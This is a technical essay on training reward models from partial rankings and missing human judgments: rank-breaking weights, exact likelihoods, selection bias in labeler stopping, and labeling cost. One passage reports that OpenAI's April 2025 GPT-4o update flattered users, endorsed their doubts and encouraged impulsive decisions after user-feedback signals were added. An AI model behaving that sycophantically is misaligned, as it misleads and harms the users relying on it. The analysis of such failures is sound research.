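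Applying the rule to an answer requires knowing everything that ranks below it. Khetan and Oh call an item a separator if the record shows whether each other item ranks above or below it, and at least one ranks below. In their example, a user ranks a first, then b, c and d in no known order, then e, then f. This record implies twelve pairs, but only six are usable.

| Higher item | Pairs in the record | Usable? |
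|---|---|---|
| a | a over b, c, d, e and f | Yes, all five at the same weight |
| b, c or d | Each over e and f, six pairs in total | No |
| e | e over f | Yes |

The user certainly prefers b to e, but the learner must leave that pair out. Items c and d may also rank below b, but the record doesn't show whether they do, and using b over e without b's comparisons with c and d breaks the rule. Item f is not a separator because nothing ranks below it.

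When a developer asks for the best and worst answers, this rule discards the information about the worst. On the bathroom menu, A is the only separator, so the usable pairs are A over B, A over C and A over D. The developer would get the same pairs by asking only for the best answer. Rank breaking can use the choice of D as worst only by adding the pairs B over D and C over D, which introduces some bias. A record of the best two answers in no order has no separators and therefore no usable pairs.

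Ranking only the worst items causes a similar problem. In one of Khetan and Oh's simulations, each user saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked only the worst eight. About 200 of the strongest items never appeared in a usable pair.

Like Han and Xu, Khetan and Oh assume that labelers don't decide where to stop after seeing the answers. If labelers do, no choice of pairs will fix the estimate.

### The cost of the exact likelihood for unordered groups

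In principle, the exact likelihood can account for the worst answer. The probability of a record with an unordered group is the sum of the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. Two full rankings agree with the best-and-worst record on the bathroom menu: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D.

The number of possible orders for a group of answers is the factorial of its size. A group of three has six. When a record gives only the best and worst of nine answers, the other seven have 5,040 possible orders. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a group of 20 has more than $10^{18}$. The paper deals with recommendation systems, where a user may click on dozens of items without ranking them.

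Ma and colleagues found a way around the sum. In the random utility model, a group G ranks above the remaining answers R if the lowest noisy value in G exceeds the highest in R. With Gumbel noise, the highest value in R itself follows a Gumbel distribution, and the probability reduces to a single integral:

$$P(G \succ R) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in G}\Big(1 - u^{\,e^{r_i}/S_R}\Big)\,du, \qquad S_R = \sum_{j \in R} e^{r_j}.$$

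For A and B above C and D, the two exponents are 5.40 and 1.99, and the integral comes to 62.8%. Adding the probabilities of the two possible orders of the top pair, 42.8% for A then B and 20.0% for B then A, gives the same result. The time to compute the integral and its derivatives grows with the cube of the group's size. On menus of four to nine answers, even the plain sum over orders is quick to compute, so a developer who trains on human rankings has little computational reason to accept the bias from splitting them into pairs.

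### What the right weights recover

Pairs are still useful for very large collections. Khetan and Oh consider records that name only the item in place p, for which the plain sum has (p − 1)! terms. Rank breaking with the allowed pairs avoids that sum, and their bounds imply that it increases the squared error by at most about a factor of p, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The consistency rule fixes the relative weights of pairs that share a separator, but not of pairs with different separators. Khetan and Oh derive a weight of 1/(m − p) for each pair whose separator is in place p on a menu of m answers. In their example, the five pairs with a as the separator get 1/5 each, and the pair e over f gets 1. Each separator's pairs therefore have a total weight of one, no matter how many answers rank below it.

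With these weights, pairs from top-k rankings gave the same error in simulation as the exact likelihood, while equal weights gave a somewhat larger error. The weighting matters most when menus differ in size. In one simulation, 1,024 users ranked the best eight of 128 items and 81,920 others each chose between two items. Equal weighting made the squared error roughly ten times larger, because each long ranking breaks into 988 pairs, and together these outweighed the single choices. A developer who mixes long rankings with ordinary pair comparisons could have the same problem.

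Consistency guarantees only that estimates approach the true values as the data grows. Khetan and Oh also trained a learner on the same number of pairs chosen at random, in violation of the rule. Its error stopped falling as the data grew, while the consistent method's error kept shrinking. With little data, however, the inconsistent method sometimes did better because its estimates varied less.

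### How the InstructGPT project handled rankings

In the 2022 InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues split each full ranking of four to nine answers into 6 to 36 pairs. They first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, but a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times in one pass.

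Averaging the losses of all the pairs from one ranking, so that each ranking produced one update, stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on new comparisons. Training also took less compute, because the model scored each answer once per ranking instead of once per pair.

This treatment solved a training problem. There was no bias to correct, because every answer but the last in a full ranking is a separator, so equal weights satisfy the rule. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* confirms that the InstructGPT method converges for rewards that are linear in known features, and shows that the exact likelihood gives estimates with lower variance. The difference is modest. If all the answers have equal utility, splitting a ranking of four into pairs loses about 6% of its information, and splitting a ranking of nine loses about 12%.

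Averaging also affects how much a long ranking counts. Lambert explains that without it, prompts with more answers would dominate the loss because they generate more pairs. But averaging gives a ranking of nine answers the same total weight as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking carries about 3.2 times as much information. Khetan and Oh's weights would give the two rankings totals of 8 and 3, a ratio much closer to 3.2. InstructGPT's weighting doesn't bias the result, but it gets less precision than it could from the long rankings, which take labelers the most work.

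### Language models trained on ranked choices

Tang and Feng tested whether richer records produce better language models. For each of about 64,000 prompts, the model in training wrote five answers and an existing reward model ranked them. They trained on several versions of these rankings with three losses: ordinary DPO, the exact Plackett–Luce loss, and one based on the Mallows-RMJ model. In that model, the chance of choosing an answer depends only on its place in an underlying order, not on the size of the utility gaps.

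The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts. For each prompt, an AI judge compares the trained model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the figures are the percentages of comparisons the trained model won. The length-controlled figure adjusts for answer length.

| Record and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
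|---|---|---|---|
| Top over bottom answer, DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Top over bottom answer, Mallows-RMJ | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Top-2 ranking split into pairs, DPO | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Winner-only, Plackett–Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Top-2 ranking, Plackett–Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Winner-only, Mallows-RMJ | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Top-2 ranking, Mallows-RMJ | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

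Naming the second-best answer added little. It made no difference with the Plackett–Luce loss, and with Mallows-RMJ it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error. Naming the third and then the fourth did not raise that score further (52.6 and 51.1). Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise.

Changing the loss made a much bigger difference. The first two rows use the same single pair per prompt, and replacing DPO with Mallows-RMJ added 8.5 points. The Plackett–Luce and DPO rows for top-2 rankings also share their data, and the exact loss scored 9.2 points higher than DPO on the pairs. Bias can't easily explain that second difference, because the pairs from a top-2 ranking satisfy the consistency rule. Overfitting is the more likely cause. Each ranking splits into seven pairs that reuse the same answers,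 and training on them took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the exact loss. Such reuse harmed the first InstructGPT reward models.

The gains over ordinary DPO are fragile, though. Most of them disappear in the length-controlled scores, which suggests that the ranked-choice models won partly by writing longer responses. The gains also depend on the judge. When Tang and Feng had a second AI model judge Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9 and the four models trained on winner-only or top-2 records scored between 24.9 and 25.8. With a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, the top-2 Mallows-RMJ version still outscored DPO, 51.0 to 49.4, but the confidence intervals overlap.

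Tang and Feng also report that their best method matched DPO's full-data result with about 40% of the data. Since their method trains on five answers per prompt and DPO trains on two, both used about the same number of answers in total.

### Rankings for robots

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) ran a cleaner comparison of the two losses. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each round of training, the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images in each of four groups by progress on the task. One reward model trained on the rankings with the exact Plackett–Luce loss, and another trained on rankings of the same size split into all their pairs. A third trained on four single pairs per round. Katkuri and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds. The figures are average success rates in percent.

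| Feedback and loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, exact loss | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, exact loss | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, exact loss | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
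| Oracle baseline, without the AI's rankings | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The exact loss did better in three of the nine matched comparisons and worse in six. Only one difference, 26% against 7% for pressing the button with rankings of five, was significant before correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.045), and it was not significant afterward (p = 0.405). With five runs per condition and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Katkuri and colleagues still read the button result as a sign that the exact loss may help with longer rankings, which is a generous interpretation. They also cite earlier work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in practice than the exact loss.

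### More information, a better loss or more labels

In theory, the amount of information in the rankings should matter most. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) shows that a full ordering of k items reduces the number of records needed by a factor of k, whereas the choice between exact likelihood and well-weighted pairs changes precision by a few percent. The only test here on rankings by people is consistent with this. Khetan and Oh fitted 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and measured how well the fitted order correlated with the individual rankings. Both methods gave a correlation of 0.309 with full rankings and 0.199 with only the top two places.

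The training experiments don't show that pattern. In the language models, the loss accounts for nearly all the improvement and the extra places in the rankings for almost none, but much of that improvement depends on answer length and on the judge. In the robot experiment, single pairs did about as well as rankings of five, even though a ranking of five equally good items carries as much information as 5.4 pairs. The number of labels had a more visible effect. When Katkuri and colleagues collected one ranking of three items per round instead of four such rankings, success at opening the drawer fell from 74% to 49% with the exact loss and from 83% to 55% with pairs, although individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

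The mismatch may arise partly because a longer ranking helps a learner only if the ranking is good. On the door task, the oracle baseline always succeeded, while no method that relied on the AI's rankings got above 54%, so the choice of loss probably wasn't what limited them. Neither training experiment used human labelers, and the language-model experiment removed human inconsistency, since its reward model gives an answer the same score every time. A tired person ordering the fourth- and fifth-best answers will be less reliable, and may decide not to order them.

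## When missing judgments depend on the answers

A labeler who stops after ranking A and B may have run out of time, or may think C and D are too bad to be worth ordering. Stopping for lack of time only makes the learner's estimates less precise. But when stopping depends on what labelers think of C and D, the estimates can be wrong, and collecting more records of the same kind won't correct them.

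### Three kinds of missing judgment

Statisticians classify missing data by why values are missing. Judgments are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to any judgment, recorded or not. For example, the labeling software might cut off a random fifth of all rankings after two places.

Judgments are missing at random if their absence depends only on judgments the labeler recorded. For example, labelers who put A first might often stop early because they see an obvious winner, while those who put B first continue. But among labelers who have given the same ranking so far, those who stop would have produced each ordering of the remaining items as often as those who continue.

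Judgments are missing not at random if their absence depends on what they would have been. Suppose that, among people who list A and B first, those who would put D last stop there, while those who prefer D to C because they don't realize it produces a poisonous gas go on to rank D third.

Nakamura, Yano and Komaki (2019), in *Learning Partially Ranked Data Based on Graph Regularization*, show why the middle case is harmless for rankings. Let π be the full ranking a labeler has in mind, and τ the record of its first t places. The probability of the record is a sum over all the full rankings that begin with τ:

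$$P(\tau) = \sum_{\pi} P(t \mid \pi)\,P(\pi) = P(t \mid \tau)\sum_{\pi} P(\pi).$$

The second step is valid if the chance of stopping at t is the same for every full ranking in the sum, which is what missing at random means here. The remaining sum is the ordinary top-k probability, so the learner can fit it and ignore the stopping rule. Labelers may therefore choose where to stop if the choice depends only on the places they have already filled.

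In the poison example the second step fails. About 63% of labelers put A and B in the first two places, and the ones who prefer C to D all stop there. If the learner counts every record that still shows the order of C and D, C wins 50% of the time, compared with 73% among all labelers. Every complete ranking that begins with A and B has the poisonous answer in third place. (Labelers who stop because nothing left is acceptable are a separate case, since their stops also carry information about acceptability.)

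The names vary across papers. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, use "missing at random" to mean that the set of items a person ranks is independent of their preferences. Others call this "missing completely at random". Sibony and colleagues consider it realistic when circumstances determine the set, such as the stock of a particular shop, but not when people choose what to rate. Migali and colleagues use "missing not at random" for any omission that depends on an item's place in the ranking. That includes every top-k format, even one with a fixed length, which is harmless by Nakamura's definition.

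### A fixed format needs a record of the menu

A fixed format can still mislead a learner if the dataset doesn't record which items people were offered. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, give an example with three items whose Plackett–Luce strengths are 14, 5 and 1. Each person ranks all three, but the dataset keeps only the top two, as a pair. The table shows the expected results for 1,140 people.

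| Full ranking | People | Pair in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 665 | 1 over 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 266 | 2 over 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 133 | 1 over 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 42 | 3 over 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 19 | 2 over 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 3 over 2 |

Of these people, 950 (83%) rank item 2 above item 3. But the dataset includes a comparison of the two items only when both beat item 1, which happens 34 times. Item 2 wins 19 of those comparisons, so it appears to beat item 3 only 56% of the time.

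The size of the error follows from the Plackett–Luce formula. If S is the sum of the strengths, the chance that item i comes first and item j second is $\theta_i\theta_j/\big(S(S-\theta_i)\big)$. Dividing this by the chance of the reverse order gives odds of

$$\frac{S-\theta_j}{S-\theta_i},$$

which is 19 to 15 for items 2 and 3, although the true odds are 5 to 1. On the bathroom menu the same practice would make C appear to beat D 51% of the time instead of 73%.

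Keeping the menu removes the bias without extra work by the labeler. If the menu held three items and the record is "1 over 2", then item 3 came last, so those 665 people also preferred item 2 to item 3, as did the 266 who chose 2 over 1. Adding the 19 who chose 2 over 3 directly gives 950 out of 1,140, which is the true 83%. A developer who can keep only one pair per ranking could instead pick two places at random each time. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues point out that this amounts to picking two items at random, which causes no bias.

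In rank-dependent coarsening, a process keeps only certain places in the ranking, regardless of which items occupy them. Under Plackett–Luce, the resulting pairs provably always favour the better item, so a learner gets the order right even if the gaps are wrong. This is not guaranteed for other populations. Suppose 80% of people rank three items 1, 2, 3, 10% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 10% rank them 3, 2, 1. If the dataset keeps only the second and third places, item 1 loses every comparison it appears in, although 80% of people like it best.

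### When the omission depends on the item

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues also describe a process that makes recovery impossible. It deletes item 1 from every ranking that doesn't put it last and leaves the other rankings intact. The dataset would therefore be the same whether the people who don't put item 1 last all put it first or all put it second.

Assuming that any unlisted item came last worked for the top-two pairs, but it would make matters worse here because it would place item 1 last in every record. The right way to interpret a missing item depends on why it is missing. The rankings alone don't show this, since a ranking of two items from a menu of three looks the same in both datasets.

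A labeler who is wary of medical advice could easily leave out an answer that recommends a drug, for fear of endorsing it, unless it is plainly the worst option. A learner trained on these rankings would predict that labelers dislike such answers.

### Recovering an order from censored positions

A learner can handle a large class of omissions between these extremes without knowing the details. Migali and colleagues define positional censoring as a rule that determines which places in a ranking the record compares. A winner-only rule compares first place with every other place, while another rule might compare only the last two places. Each labeler may follow a different rule, and the learner needn't know which, but the rule must not depend on the labeler's ranking.

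Their algorithm, PIRATE, makes the two assumptions about labelers mentioned earlier: strict complete consensus, and some chance of every possible ranking. Consensus makes the majority in the records trustworthy. Swapping C and D in any ranking leaves the pair in the same two places, so a positional rule records their comparison in both versions or in neither. If C is truly better, the version with C above D is more common, so C wins more than half of its recorded comparisons with D. The assumption that every ranking is possible ensures that such comparisons are recorded. If everybody put A first, winner-only feedback would contain no comparisons among B, C and D.

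The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair of items, it counts the records that compare them, N, and the share that each item won.
2. It draws an arrow from the item with the larger share to the other if that share exceeds one half by more than a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(3Tn/\delta)/N}$. Here T is the total number of records, n is the number of items and δ is the acceptable chance of error.
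3. It follows chains of arrows. If there is an arrow from A to B and another from B to C, it places A above C even if no record compares them.
4. It counts how many items each item can reach along the arrows. When the best item reaches all n − 1 others, the next reaches n − 2, and so on for as many places as the developer wants, it returns the order. Until then it asks for more records.

The margin is hard to meet. With top-2 rankings of the bathroom menu and a 5% chance of error, an arrow from C to D would typically require about 600 rankings. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the Plackett–Luce formula.

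Chains matter because censoring can leave some pairs nearly unobserved. Migali and colleagues analyze a three-item case where the data include only the comparison between first and second place. If labelers agree almost perfectly, they keep comparing the same two items and the third hardly ever appears. The third item reaches the top two only when labelers disagree somewhat, so the learner does best with moderately inconsistent labelers.

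In the main simulation, labelers ranked 15 items under a Plackett–Luce model, and each record gave the order of the top three and the order of the bottom three. The standard methods Rank Centrality, Borda count, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs all failed to find the true order in runs of up to ten million records. A simplified version of PIRATE, which draws an arrow for any majority, however small, found the true order.

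A smaller example from the same paper shows why Borda count, which scores an item by the share of its comparisons that it wins, fails. Suppose two items are excellent and nearly equal in strength, one is mediocre and one is terrible, and the recorded comparisons are between first and second place and between third and fourth. The excellent items are mostly compared with each other, so each wins about half the time. The mediocre item is mostly compared with the terrible one and nearly always wins, so it gets the highest score.

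PIRATE's advantage was much smaller on real preferences. It did slightly better than the other methods on a dataset of sushi rankings with the same censoring applied, and about as well as them on film ratings. It also needs many people to judge the same items, so it suits a leaderboard of models better than a training set in which most answers appear on a single menu shown to a single labeler. It returns only a ranking, without estimating how far apart the items are in utility.

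Its assumptions don't cover labelers who skip particular content. If someone refuses to rank answers about self-harm, those answers are left out regardless of where they would have ranked, and the swapping argument no longer works. The argument also fails for the labelers who stop when they notice the poison, because their stopping rule depends on their own ranking.

### Where judgments disappear in practice

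Labelers made many of the missing judgments, and developers then removed them. The discarded "Neither response is valid" judgments in HelpSteer2-Preference are an example. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers, and those who didn't choose this option had to pick one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the "neither" option was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The instructions for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limit the option to pairs where both answers rate 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness and the problems are egregious.

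Under these instructions, whether a comparison is missing depends on how good the answers are. That doesn't by itself show that the remaining comparisons give wrong utility gaps. Fewer than 10% of the HelpSteer2 tasks had under three usable annotations, and these include tasks that annotators skipped because they couldn't rate them well. It is more certain that the dataset loses information about how good the answers are in absolute terms. For example, if one annotator in four says that neither answer is valid and the other three choose a winner, the pair can enter the dataset as an ordinary preference. The annotators also rated each answer separately before comparing the two, so a developer could check whether the excluded judgments concern unusually poor answers.

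The team also averaged the three most similar annotations for each task and dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. They reasoned that a near-zero average signals low confidence and that such samples would add noise. This filter and one that removed samples with widely spread annotations together raised a measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88.

But removing disagreement makes preferences look more decisive than they are. Suppose three annotators compare C and D, whose true Bradley–Terry gap is 1, and each expresses only a slight preference. A two-to-one split averages to a third of a point and rounds to zero, so the task is removed and only unanimous verdicts remain. All three favour C 39% of the time and D 2% of the time. C therefore wins 95% of the remaining tasks, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would estimate a gap of 3. This matters little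 if the reward model only has to put the better answer first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best reward model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with 94.1, but that benchmark tests only which of two answers gets the higher score.

Dropping awkward judgments is older than language-model training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) let people mark two clips of a simulated agent as incomparable, and left those comparisons out of the training data. They kept pairs that people marked as equally good and treated them as ties.

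Leaderboards sometimes recode "both are bad" votes instead of dropping them. 3D GameDev Arena, for example, counts a vote against both games as half a win for each. Suppose half of all voters on C and D choose "both are bad" and the rest split in the usual 73 to 27. Recoding gives C 62% of the points, which implies a gap of about 0.5 instead of 1. Dropping the votes would leave the gap at 1, which is correct if the people who rejected both would have split the same way when forced to choose.

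More judgments are missing when users choose whether to give feedback, because most never do. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The article adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

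OpenAI reports no comparison between users who vote and those who don't, so this episode may not be the case of selection bias it is sometimes taken to be. Correcting for who votes would help only if voters like agreeable answers more than other users do. If nearly everyone likes such answers in the moment, a vote from every user on every answer would have produced the same result.

The clearest measurement of selection comes from music. Nakamura and colleagues cite Marlin and Zemel (2009), who showed that music ratings are not missing at random. Whether someone rates a song can be evidence of how much they like it. Sibony and colleagues make the same point about rankings. If people mostly rank things they like, an item's presence in a ranking gives information about its absolute position as well as its order relative to the other items listed.

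### How much damage is possible

Before trying to repair a dataset, a developer can calculate how much the missing judgments could change the result. Suppose 1,000 labelers each compare two answers, and 80 of them skip the task or reject both answers. Of the other 920, 600 prefer the first answer, or about 65%. If all 80 would have chosen the second answer if pressed, the share of all labelers who prefer the first is 600 out of 1,000. If all 80 would have chosen the first, it is 680 out of 1,000. The true share is therefore between 60% and 68%, whatever reasons the 80 had for not choosing.

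In general, if a fraction q of the judgments is missing and the recorded share is s, the true share lies between

$$(1-q)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-q)\,s + q.$$

The width of the range is q. In the example, the first answer is ahead in every case, and the utility gap is between 0.41 and 0.75 under Bradley–Terry. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. A developer who only needs the order does not need to narrow the range further.

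The same calculation gives a wide range for thumbs votes. If 1,000 users see an answer and 50 of them vote, 40 up and 10 down, the approval rate among voters is 80%, but the rate among all users could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. A million votes at the same participation rate wouldn't narrow that range. Narrowing it requires an assumption or another kind of data.

### Reasons, weights and models

The easiest extra data to collect is the reason for each skip. A labeling tool could ask the labeler to choose between "out of time", "can't judge this" and "all the remaining answers are unacceptable". A learner could treat judgments skipped for lack of time as close to missing at random, and treat "all the remaining answers are unacceptable" as a judgment. HelpSteer2's annotators made a similar distinction by either skipping a task or rejecting both answers, but neither choice gave the dataset a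 usable comparison.

Knowing why an annotator didn't rank two answers still doesn't supply the missing order, and a badly designed form can distort the reason they give. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asks annotators who reject both answers to begin their explanation by stating that one response is as unhelpful as the other. An annotator who rejected both C and D would have to write this even though one advises calling a professional and the other gives a recipe for poisonous gas.

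Inverse-probability weighting is meant to correct the estimates directly. The learner estimates the probability p that a labeler would record a given judgment, and counts each recorded one 1/p times. Suppose that one in five of the labelers who notice the poison completes the ranking, while everyone who misses it does. Giving each ranking that ends C, D a weight of five then restores the true 73%. If none of the labelers who notice the poison completes the ranking, as in the original example, there are no such rankings to weight. The larger problem is that p depends on the judgment that is usually missing, so the learner can't estimate p from the incomplete records alone.

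Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tested weighting on a related problem, in which the feedback comes from actions such as copying an answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and have some use for a copy, so an answer nobody copied may be bad, or may be a good reply in a casual conversation. They took three datasets with known ratings, reduced the ratings to "liked" and "not liked", and hid some likes with a probability that depended on the rating. The table shows R², the proportion of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

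| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting performed worse than no correction on HelpSteer, about the same on UltraFeedback and slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF. This was not quite a fair test of weighting, because the weighted version still treated every uncopied answer as disliked. But it shows that correcting for uneven participation can achieve little if the learner misinterprets missing feedback.

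ImplicitRM, the researchers' own method, uses two networks to account for missing feedback. One estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates the chance that a user who likes it would act. Together they give the chance that an uncopied answer was liked, and the first network trains on those estimates instead of treating every uncopied answer as disliked. The advantage over the uncorrected method was greatest when few users acted. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of the likes were visible, and by 0.10 when 90% were.

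The copying data alone can't separate the chance that users like an answer from the chance that they copy an answer they like. Users copy an answer 18% of the time if they like it 60% of the time and copy 30% of what they like, but also if they like it 20% of the time and copy 90% of what they like. An uncopied answer has a 51% chance of being liked in the first case and a 2% chance in the second. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated chances are already correct. The good results presumably come from patterns that the networks find across many prompts. The researchers generated the missing likes themselves, and real users may be less regular.

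Nakamura and colleagues model how rankings come to be incomplete by estimating the distribution of full rankings together with the probability that a labeler with a given full ranking stops at each place. These stopping probabilities have 360 free parameters for five items and about 2.5 million for nine. To keep the problem manageable, they assume that people whose rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring items stop at similar rates.

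When the stopping depended on the hidden part of the ranking, this joint model beat a standard method that assumes data are missing at random, in simulations with 1,000 rankings of five items. When it didn't, the joint model did worse because it was estimating something it could have ignored. Another test used 15,549 ballots from an American Psychological Association election in which voters could rank five candidates. Only 5,141 voters gave a complete ranking, and 5,838 named a single candidate. When trained on at least 1,000 ballots, the joint model predicted other ballots better than the standard method did. But those other ballots were incomplete in the same way, so they can't confirm the model's estimates for the places voters left blank.

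The smoothing assumption would also fail in the poison example. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C differ by a single swap, yet labelers who hold the first ranking always stop after two places and those who hold the second never do. The method would pull these two stopping rates together, and so tend to underestimate how far the data are from missing at random.

### Asking some labelers to finish

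Weighting and modeling both require information about people who don't respond, and a developer can get it by asking a random sample of them. Of 1,000 labelers who see the bathroom menu, the developer might choose 100 at random, require a full ranking from each, and let the others stop when they like. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the missing judgments of the other 900 don't affect these 100 rankings.

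About 73 of the 100 would put C above D, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Without a model of the labeler, even unlimited top-2 rankings only narrowed that share to between 27% and 90%. The developer can also compare the two groups. If 46 of the 100 rank the answers A, B, C, D or B, A, C, D, while nobody in the free group completes such a ranking, then labelers' decisions to stop clearly depend on the order of C and D. The comparison also gives the probabilities needed for weighting, where they are above zero.

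The method depends on people giving real judgments even when they would rather not. If 20 of the 100 people guess the order of C and D, the share falls from 73% to 68%. There is some evidence that forced choices carry information. HelpSteer2's annotators had to choose a winner between valid answers even when the difference was small, and they showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This is weaker evidence about pairs with no valid answer, because the annotators could decline to choose between those.

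The 100 chosen by lot must also be required to rank every menu they are given. If they can skip the menus they find distasteful, the original problem returns on a smaller scale, and the developer must again calculate a worst case, with q now equal to the share who refused. Each forced ranking also takes a labeler longer than the short one it replaces.

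## What each kind of judgment costs the labeler

Ranking all four bathroom answers takes longer than naming the best two, but perhaps only slightly, because the labeler has to read all four either way. Reading and comparing each take time, and a format that saves time on one can waste it on the other.

### A simple cost model

Suppose that reading an answer takes $a$ seconds, and that comparing two answers the labeler has already read takes $b$ seconds. A judgment that involves $m$ answers and $n$ mental comparisons then takes

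$$a\,m + b\,n$$

seconds. To find the best of several answers, a labeler can keep the best so far in mind and compare each new one with it, so picking a winner from s answers takes s − 1 comparisons. A full ranking of four takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons, and a full ranking of nine takes 36.

The table restates the earlier information count for equally good answers in pair-equivalents. One pair-equivalent is the information in a single pair judgment. The figure for best-and-worst judgments assumes that the learner uses the exact likelihood.

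| Format | Pair-equivalents | Comparisons | Information per answer read | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Winner of four | 1.5 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Top 2 of four | 2.8 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Best and worst of four | 3.6 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Full ranking of four | 3.8 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Full ranking of nine | 12.3 | 36 | 1.37 | 0.34 |

The single pair does best per comparison and the longest ranking does best per answer read, so the best format depends on the length of the answers. If a comparison takes 10 seconds, a labeler produces the following number of pair-equivalents per hour:

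| Format | One-line answers (3 s to read) | Paragraphs (30 s) | Full pages (2 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 225 | 51 | 14 |
| Winner of four | 129 | 36 | 11 |
| Top 2 of four | 165 | 60 | 19 |
| Best and worst of four | 208 | 76 | 24 |
| Full ranking of four | 192 | 77 | 26 |
| Full ranking of nine | 115 | 71 | 31 |

Pairs are the most efficient choice for one-line answers, rankings of four for paragraphs, and rankings of nine for pages. Picking only the best of four is less efficient than judging a pair at every length. The lengths at which one method overtakes another depend on how people sort. A labeler who inserts each new answer into an ordered list, starting from the middle, needs at most 21 comparisons to rank nine answers, which would make rankings of nine the most efficient for paragraphs too.

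The model also implies, surprisingly, that the top places in a ranking yield the least information per comparison. Picking the best of s answers yields 2(1 − 1/s) pair-equivalents for s − 1 comparisons, or 2/s per comparison. The first pick from nine answers therefore yields 0.22 per comparison, while ordering the last two yields 1. With paragraph-length answers, a labeler who stops after the top 2 of four saves 10 seconds out of 180 and gives up a quarter of the information. If top-k rankings are worth using, the later judgments must be noisier or more unpleasant than the model assumes.

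Noise could easily reverse these results, since information falls with the square of the noise. For paragraphs, a ranking of four loses its advantage over pairs if the labeler's noise is 22% greater when judging four answers than when judging two. At that level of noise, a labeler would put B above C on the bathroom menu 69% of the time instead of 73%. For pages, a list of nine loses its advantage over a list of four if the noise is 10% greater for the longer list.

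### How long the judgments take

Long answers take minutes to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose between two long answers to a difficult question about a document. A plain choice took 419 seconds, presumably spent mostly on reading.

Comparing familiar items is much faster. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports timings from Boston, where residents voted on how to spend part of the city's budget. They took a median of 61 seconds to approve four projects out of ten. Some of them then judged four pairs of projects by value for money, which took 14 seconds, or 3.5 seconds per pair. Even if comparing two long answers took ten times as long, reading them would still take most of the time, and ranking several answers at once would be better under the model.

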